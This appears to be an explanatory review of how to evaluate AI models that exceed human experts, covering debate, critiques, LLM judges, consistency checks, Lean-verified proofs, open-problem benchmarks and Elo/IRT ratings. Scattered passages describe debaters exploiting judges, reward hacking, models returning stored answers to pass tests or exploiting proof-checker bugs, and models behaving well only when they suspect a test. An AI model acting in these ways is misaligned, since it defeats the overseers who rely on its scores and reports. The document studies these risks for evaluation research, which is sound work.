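If the model improves to 98%, the same strategy gives 98.6%. The advantage almost disappears because by then the person knows hardly anything that the model doesn't.

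For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that most people can't answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew that the model was right most but not all of the time. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75%, so participants would have scored higher by always copying its answers.

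Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them rely on the model less, which helped when it was wrong, but they did not score significantly better overall (73%, compared with 69% for the others). The probabilities they gave for their answers were also less accurate by Brier score. In 72 conversations, participants got the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation.

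These results fit a review, cited by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments on people working with AI. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. A sandwiching experiment should therefore always report how well people would have done by accepting every answer the AI gave.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two copies of a strong model each defend one of two possible answers, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and picks one. The method dates from 2018 and assumes that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually score a debate by how often the judge picks the right answer. They compare this with the judge's accuracy before reading the debate, or with the accuracy of a judge who hears from a single adviser.

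Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Half of the judges held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges were also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335. Debate had a clear advantage over the single adviser for people with mainstream views (15.2 points), but the 4.7-point advantage for sceptics could have been chance.

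The single adviser was easy to beat because the researchers assigned it the wrong side half the time. A judge who always believed it would have been right on only 50% of claims. An ordinary model asked for its honest opinion would do better, and in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, such a model was right 75% of the time.

A newer experiment used stronger debaters and compared human judges with AI ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers gave about half of the human judges a false belief about the topic beforehand. The table shows some of the results, for AI judges that were not given a false belief and for human judges.

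| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate clearly helped people, who reached a final accuracy of 57.6%, compared with 49% when they had a single adviser. But 57.6% is poor for a measuring instrument, and asking GPT-5.2 directly would have been much more accurate. The evaluator can improve accuracy by keeping only the verdicts that judges were confident about. In the data from individual judges and discussion groups, verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

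Debate can be useful for training even when the judge is often wrong. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose scoring a method by how much it favours truth-telling over deception. If a judge picks the true side in 57.6% of debates, the honest debater wins about 15 percentage points more often than the dishonest one, so training rewards honesty on average. That small advantage could disappear if the debaters learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

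Adding judges doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges true or false beliefs in their instructions and had them discuss the debate. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree on a verdict reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. The copies tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. Discussion among seven judges drawn from different models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

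Carro and colleagues also describe earlier work that helps explain why results vary so much. Debate was more useful when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who just answered the question. Another 2026 study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Strong AI judges may therefore gain little because they already know most of what the debaters could tell them.

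### Critiques

AI critique is a less symmetrical form of help, in which one model writes a solution and another looks for faults in it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the first model then replies to the critique, and an AI judge reads the solution, critique and reply before giving a verdict. Training on these verdicts led to less reward hacking, meaning solutions that earn a high score without doing what the developer wanted, than standard training on an AI's feedback. Carro and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking.

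A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a related kind of help with human judges instead of AI judges. Two groups read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online, and one group also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, and the guidance gave no overall advantage. Perhaps people mostly looked for support for what they had already read.

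Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most tests of such help hadn't used subtle, misleading errors. These errors matter most because training on human ratings tends to remove the obvious ones. They also found that a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deliberately planted flaws did little better than guessing on the errors their own training had produced.

Evaluators have little experience with these methods outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

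### What an answer key leaves unproved

All of these experiments use questions whose answers someone knows, because otherwise nobody could measure how often the judges were right. The methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, so an evaluator who trusts them there has to assume that a method that works on questions too hard for the judge will also work on questions too hard for every expert.

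This could fail in several ways. An expert can recognise a misleading argument because somebody has already worked out why it is wrong, but nobody has done that for a new question. In most of the debates described here, the researchers told a model which side to argue. A model with its own reasons to hide something might argue differently, or be honest whenever it suspected a test. A method may also look reliable until a model has trained against it for a long time, as happened with the raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

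Evaluators can go somewhat beyond the individual expert by combining partial knowledge. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from labels of this kind, which say only that one option is wrong. Suppose each question has $K$ options and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. A model that is wrong will then have picked the ruled-out option once in $K-1$ times. If this happens on a share $m$ of all questions, the model's accuracy is

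$$A=1-(K-1)\,m$$

If each question has four options and on 5% of questions the model picks one that an expert has ruled out, its estimated accuracy is 85%, even though no expert knew the full answer to any question. The estimate will be too high if the model's mistakes are mostly plausible ones that experts can't rule out. The method also requires that the experts together know enough to rule out the wrong answers.

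### Why a weak judge saves so little

Even when experts can supply the right answers, their time is expensive. An evaluator might have experts grade a small sample, have an LLM judge grade thousands of answers, and use the sample to correct the judge's bias. If experts give answer $j$ a score $s_j$ of 1 or 0 and the judge gives it $\tilde s_j$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

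where the judge alone grades $N$ answers and both grade another $n$. If the judge passes 82% of the large set, and experts pass 8 percentage points more than the judge does in the small one, the estimate is 90%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels this can save. The judge's help is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

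$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They then proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half if the judge's scores are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. In that case $\tau$ is at most 2, so even an unlimited number of free judgments can't cut the expert labels needed by more than half.

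Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and that the judge is also right 90% of the time. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. Half of the rejections are therefore mistakes, and only an expert can tell which ones. In this example $\rho^2$ is 0.39 and $\tau$ is 1.64, so an evaluator would need about 610 expert labels instead of 1,000. A judge who was wrong only 1% of the time would raise $\tau$ to almost 10.

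Without correction, a weak judge rewards models for repeating its mistakes, just as flawed human labels do. Dorner and colleagues proved that on yes-or-no questions this can completely reverse the ranking of models that are all better than the judge. When they used Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models on a test of general knowledge, the ranking was badly out of order.

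The savings in expert labels were often well below a factor of two in the experiments, and exceeded it mainly when leading models judged a much weaker one. The proof covers only right-or-wrong scores, randomly chosen expert labels, and estimates that are correct on average and ignore what the questions are about. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the savings somewhat, but the limit of two still held at the frontier for the standard correction method. Choosing which answers the experts grade could help a little more.

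The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, because the judge can then be right more often than the model. It also doesn't apply if the evaluator has other information about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), though not a direct reply to the theorem, builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. If a judge passes a share $t$ of right answers, a share $f$ of wrong ones and a share $g$ of all answers, the model's accuracy is

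$$b=\frac{g-f}{t-f}$$

With $g=0.82$, $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, this gives 90%. But if the evaluator wrongly believes $t$ is 0.95, the result is 85%. The evaluator has to estimate the error rates, and they may change when a new model makes new kinds of mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to any imperfect grader, including people hired to label data. It is especially restrictive for safety tests, in which a good model rarely fails. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are unsafe and a judge correctly classifies 98% of both safe and unsafe replies. Among 10,000 replies, the judge flags 98 of the 100 unsafe ones and 198 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. When the judge is used alongside randomly chosen expert labels to measure the failure rate, each expert label is only as informative as about one and a half labels would be without the judge.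 As the model becomes safer, the judge has to become more accurate to remain that useful.

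## Checks that need no human answer

A judge who knows much less than a model can sometimes prove it wrong. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because no team can win without getting past the group stage. The judge can see this without knowing how good Argentina is or waiting for the tournament.

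Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for cases where nobody can say whether any single answer is right. The evaluator looks for inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that are related in such a way that the correct answers, whatever they are, must obey a rule $Q$. The model $f$ should then obey it too:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\ \Rightarrow\ Q\bigl(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\bigr)$$

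Here $P$ is the relation between the inputs. In the football example, $P$ is that winning requires surviving the group stage, and $Q$ is that the probability of winning can't exceed the probability of surviving the group stage. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Chess engines play so much better than people that no person can correct their evaluation of a position. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues compared its ratings of positions that should have the same value.

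| Positions compared | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A board without pawns, and the same board rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Before and after the move Leela recommends | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| A position, and the same position with the colours swapped | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, so the last column shows serious mistakes. In one, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but after that move its estimate was 0%.

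These percentages don't show how often Leela goes wrong in play. The boards in the top row were random, and each had seven rotated or reflected versions, any of which could produce a large difference. The check would also miss any case where Leela misjudged two equivalent positions by the same amount. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did. Evaluators will probably need such programs more as models improve and failures become rarer.

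Language models broke the rules more often when they made forecasts. The probabilities they gave for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of questions for GPT-4 and 52.6% for GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested Bayes' rule, $P(A\mid B)\,P(B)=P(B\mid A)\,P(A)$, which holds because both sides equal the chance that $A$ and $B$ both happen. GPT-4 had a "strong" violation on 58.8% of these questions. Comparing this figure with the 10.9% exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of 0.04 counted as strong.

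Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question before answering reduced its strong violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%. It did not help with the other rules, and violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer can therefore reduce violations of the rule that an evaluator tests without making the model more consistent in general.

In the legal experiments, GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, first on their real criminal records and then on altered ones. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the real record but granted it when the record was made worse. Another model predicted whether court cases involved a human-rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that mattered most to its prediction, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped. These inconsistencies show that the decisions are unreliable, even if nobody knows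 the right verdicts. But a model that refused everyone bail would never grant it on a worse record, so a low rate of inconsistency doesn't mean the decisions are good.

### What an inconsistency costs

A model might give a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, for a total of 120%. If it bets according to those probabilities, it should pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if the candidate doesn't. A bettor can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not the candidate wins. If the probabilities added up to 80%, the bettor could make the same profit by buying both tickets from the model.

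Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Their bettor trades in a market with a logarithmic payoff, which makes errors near 0% and 100% more expensive. If the model gives an event probability $p$ and its opposite $q$, the guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

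$V$ is 0.041 for the pair 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers chose 0.010 as the threshold for failing a check. Like 0.5 and 0.6, the pair 0.89 and 0.01 misses a total of 1 by 0.1, but its $V$ is 0.057, nearly six times as high. That makes sense because confusing a 1% chance with an 11% chance is a worse mistake than confusing 50% with 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks on an event and its opposite.

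### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

An evaluator can measure a forecaster's consistency today but has to wait for outcomes to measure its accuracy, so consistency would be very useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared the two across forecasters built on eight language models, measuring accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The best predictor was the rule that $P(A)\,P(B\mid A)$ should equal $P(A \text{ and } B)$. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the rule that $P(A)$ and $P(\text{not } A)$ should sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

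The difference between the rules may arise because some are easier to satisfy. A forecaster who always says 50% never breaks the rule about opposites but fails the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

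Newer models still have this problem. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and asked it questions from ForecastBench, along with related questions they had generated. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 1, but the total was typically off by about 0.2, much like the 60% and 60% in the example. The researchers then tried several ways of correcting the forecasts.

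| Correction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of rules about totals |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Combine ten separate forecasts of the same event | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

Two of the methods made the forecasts perfectly consistent, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained model produced the most accurate forecasts, even though it left some inconsistencies. Its input included the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, and without that reasoning the improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Its training also used the outcomes of past questions, so consistency alone didn't produce the gain.

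Results also depend on how hard the rules are to satisfy. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple consistency measures. Both compared a model's answers about the possible outcomes of a single event, which are probably easier to keep consistent than answers to separate questions asked in separate conversations.

### Consistently wrong

The main limit of the method is that wrong answers can be consistent with each other. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, then varied each question, for instance by rewording it, translating it or shuffling the options. Of 2,014 wrong results, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent, and in more than three quarters of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

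Inconsistency was still a useful warning of error. By their counts, 34% of the inconsistent results were wrong, compared with 6% of the highly consistent ones. An evaluator who kept only the highly consistent results would cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but repeated sampling couldn't find the errors that remained.

Comparing different models doesn't solve this either, because models can share mistakes, just as human raters can share a misconception. The two models were both wrong on 282 of the items that both answered, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent.

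### Proofs that nobody has to understand first

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, which is a stronger test than looking for contradictions. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. Checking a step doesn't require knowing why it is useful, so the kernel can check a proof that nobody could have found by following the rules blindly.

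A striking example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with the company's model Claude. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all of it compiled without errors that same day and that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

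The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It used four criteria: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers can test the last three.

Understanding the proof takes much longer than checking it by computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed it by computer and, with help from AI models, began writing an explanation for human readers. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove, although the correctness of the proof was already settled. Human raters, by contrast, can approve a wrong argument because it reads well.

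A kernel can have bugs, and people found some in Lean's during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes worries that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also supervised Claude in writing a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) points out that the compiler used to build this checker could have bugs, and that the proof assumes standard set theory is consistent.

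### Proving the wrong thing

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might write it as

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers }a,b,c,n\text{ with }n\geq 3$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. This mistake does little harm, since Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement required $n$ to be at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's theorem.

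For the Riemann hypothesis, this check was fairly easy. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, an expert-reviewed mathematics library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. People have to read only the statement and its definitions, however long the proof is.

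Some statements are much longer. A company called Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. People can also mistake what a proof covers. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came with verified code could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been verified.

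A valid proof can also be badly written or fail to credit earlier work. In a test by First Proof (2026), thirty experts graded AI solutions to research problems and judged that only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 had adequate citations.

### Problems that nobody has solved

If a program can check an answer, the evaluator doesn't need to know the answer in advance. Epoch AI used this to build a test from unsolved mathematical problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had tried and failed to find one, but a computer can quickly check all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and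 Claude.

However, each open problem can be used only once. After a solution is published, later models may have read it, so Epoch AI retires the problem. *About FrontierMath* explains that the benchmark therefore doesn't give models a percentage score. A first solution proves that a model can do something new, but not how the next model compares. The supply of problems is also shrinking. Djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems in the last few months.

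Failures are also hard to interpret. Epoch estimates that at least 10% of its problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that its programs could confirm. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch has also withdrawn two problems because their checking programs might have rejected correct solutions.

Assigning credit is also difficult. A team used AI to solve one of the problems, but an author said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Epoch first counted this as a human solution, then in September added a separate category for problems solved by people and AI together. People also still decide how important each problem is.

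Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use a fixed set of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. Models work without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem, and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. This setup allows a percentage score and avoids most of the uncertainty over credit. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems, and four other systems scored 0%. The test can't yet separate those four, just as a saturated test can't separate models at the top of its scale. It will also become less useful for later models as solutions are published.

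### Scores without a ceiling

Optimisation tasks are easier to reuse because the model has to produce the best result it can, rather than solve a problem once and for all. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives three examples. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs, PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve another model after its initial training, and ALE-Bench measures how well they can write solvers for problems with many constraints.

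On tests like these, a model's score can keep rising after it passes the human result. An expert who cuts a program's running time from 10 seconds to 4 makes it 2.5 times as fast, for a score of 2.5. A model that cuts it to 1 second scores 10, and a later model that cuts it to half a second scores 20. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a model's score stops rising soon after the model becomes more efficient than people.

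The scale still has a limit, because no program can run in zero time, but usually nobody knows where that limit is, as with the Brier score. The scoring program also has to check that the faster version still gives correct results. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers.

### How much of alignment these checks reach

Computers can check some of the behaviour people want from an aligned model. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a formal specification. Logs can show whether an agent opened a file it had no permission to open, or whether it ran the tests it claims to have run. Consistency checks can help detect flattery. If two users ask the same factual question but express opposite opinions, the model should give both the same answer.

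But someone has to write the rule, and it may not capture what people meant, just as a formal statement may not capture the intended theorem. An agent forbidden to delete a user's files could obey and still destroy the user's work by emptying every file. Much of what people want from a model, such as not misleading anyone, has no formal definition to check against.

Intent is even harder to check, because a model that shares its developers' aims and one that behaves well only because it expects a test can give identical answers. When they do, no check on those answers can tell the two models apart. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency tests might expose lies, assuming that the truth is easier to keep consistent. Such tests might catch a model that makes up a new lie each time, but not one that repeats the same false story or misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention.

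Advice often has no correct answer to check it against. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrowed methods from economists who study what people would pay for things that have no market price. They had six models advise households on whether to vote for cleaner rivers and lakes at various tax levels. Sensible advice should become less favourable as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this check because it always recommended a yes vote to a household with an income of $75,000, even when the tax was $3,000 a year.

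The two newest models passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score. Claude Sonnet 5's advice implied that the household should pay up to about $1,155 a year for an improvement in local water quality, and GPT-5.6 Terra's implied $1,623 for the same improvement. People in the original survey were willing to pay about $316. The tests can't show which of the three figures is closest to what the household ought to pay. The survey figure isn't necessarily the right answer, because people's own valuations are uncertain and a good adviser might have reason to disagree with them.

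## Ranking models against each other

In 1970, a programmer could measure how well a chess engine played by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. Engines were much weaker than grandmasters, so a move that a grandmaster called a blunder usually was one. Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this method would have worked for decades and then failed in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters choose aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later, engines were better than the best people, and grandmasters' grades would no longer have measured how well they played.

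A grandmaster who kept losing to chess engines couldn't necessarily tell a slightly better engine from a vastly better one. Chess programmers avoided this problem by having engines play each other. According to Manheim, we know from those games that engines didn't pull far ahead of the best people until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

### How a rating works

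Chess players and engines get Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) quotes his description from 1961 of a player's strength "as computed from his performance in competition with other players". If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of player A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 0.76 per game on average, and a player 400 points above should score 0.91. After each game the rating moves in proportion to the surprise. If the maximum change is 20 points, the 200-point favourite gains about 5 for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

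This works because the rules of chess settle who won, so nobody has to understand the moves. Most language model tasks have no such rules. If two models read the same medical scan, a person or an LLM judge has to decide which reading is better, and the rating is only as reliable as that judge. Manheim gives the example of a model that detects a cancer no human can see. Its correct diagnosis counts as a mistake unless someone checks a year later whether the patient fell ill.

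Even in chess, ratings don't show how far a player is from perfect play. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. An engine rated 200 points above the second best might be almost perfect or still 1,000 points short of perfection. The board game Hex is an exception when the board is small. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, on which an existing program plays perfectly. It set that program's rating at zero, so every other rating showed the distance from perfect play.

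A single number also can't describe players who do well against some opponents and badly against others. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would all get the same Elo rating, so Elo would predict an even contest between any two of them, although the result is certain. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) therefore says Elo has no predictive power in such games.

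*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a less extreme example with three players and warns that near-identical copies of a player can distort the ratings. The table shows Elo's predictions if each pair played equally often and if someone entered a very large number of copies of player B.

| | True win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with many copies of B |
|---|---|---|---|
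| A beats B | 55% | 67% | 55% |
| B beats C | 52% | 64% | 52% |
| A beats C | 90% | 78% | 57% |

With one copy of each player, every prediction is off by about 12 points. With many copies of B, games against B dominate the calculation, and the Elo ratings barely reflect how badly C does against A. AI rankings often include several versions of the same model, so they could easily have this problem.

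### Strong on average

A high rating can be badly misleading. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that Go programs far above human level lost to opponents trained to exploit them. The original adversarial program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One of the researchers then learned the attack and beat several top programs without a computer's help.

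Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: KataGo versions trained on examples of the attack, a program trained through nine rounds against successively updated attackers, and a program built on a different type of neural network. None withstood newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of games, although training it took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The attack worked less well when the defender searched more moves ahead. *ResTNet* (2024) later reported that another network design substantially reduced an attacker's success rate, which had averaged 70%, but this is only a partial defence.

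The attacker beats the Go program KataGo, and KataGo beats people, but people can easily learn to defend against the attacker and beat it, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's rating was an accurate average over the opponents it had played, but none of them had looked for this weakness. Likewise, a chatbot could rank first for refusing harmful requests and still comply every time with one kind of wording that the test doesn't include.

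### One scale for models and tests

Most AI tests aren't games between models, but an evaluator can treat each question as an opponent that a model beats by answering correctly. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from human testing, uses nearly the same formula as Elo. The chance that model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which controls how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% with a discrimination of 1 and 95% with a discrimination of 3. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of right and wrong answers.

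*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose every benchmark has a discrimination of 1 and a weak model scores 50% on an easy test. A better model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, so it is two units above the weak model, and the hard test is two units harder than the easy one. A third model that scores 88% on the hard test is then four units above the weak one and should score about 98% on the easy test.

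Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum, and Epoch AI describes its values as meaningless on their own. A model's value can also shift slightly when new results arrive, even if its own benchmark scores haven't changed.

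The scale is better suited to showing change. In the original data, the best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This isn't conclusive, because when Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

One number can't fully describe a model. For example, Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any new evidence. A new benchmark's estimated difficulty is probably too high at first, because few models have done well on it.

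Statistical tools made for school exams can give less reliable estimates when applied to AI benchmarks, because the data differ. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than exams do, and that the test-takers' abilities may form clusters.

### Human levels on the same scale

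An ability of 2.65 means little to most readers, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the scale. It collected published human scores and treated each group of people as if it were another model.

| Group | Estimated ability | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Passed by models in late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
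| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Just above GPT-5, at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

The order is plausible, but the lab got it only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests and visual puzzles that people find easy. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The formula gives credit for doing well on tests where models score poorly, and average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests of that kind, while experts had mostly taken science tests. Nobody had given the average humans the hardest science questions, so the data contained little that would lower their estimate.

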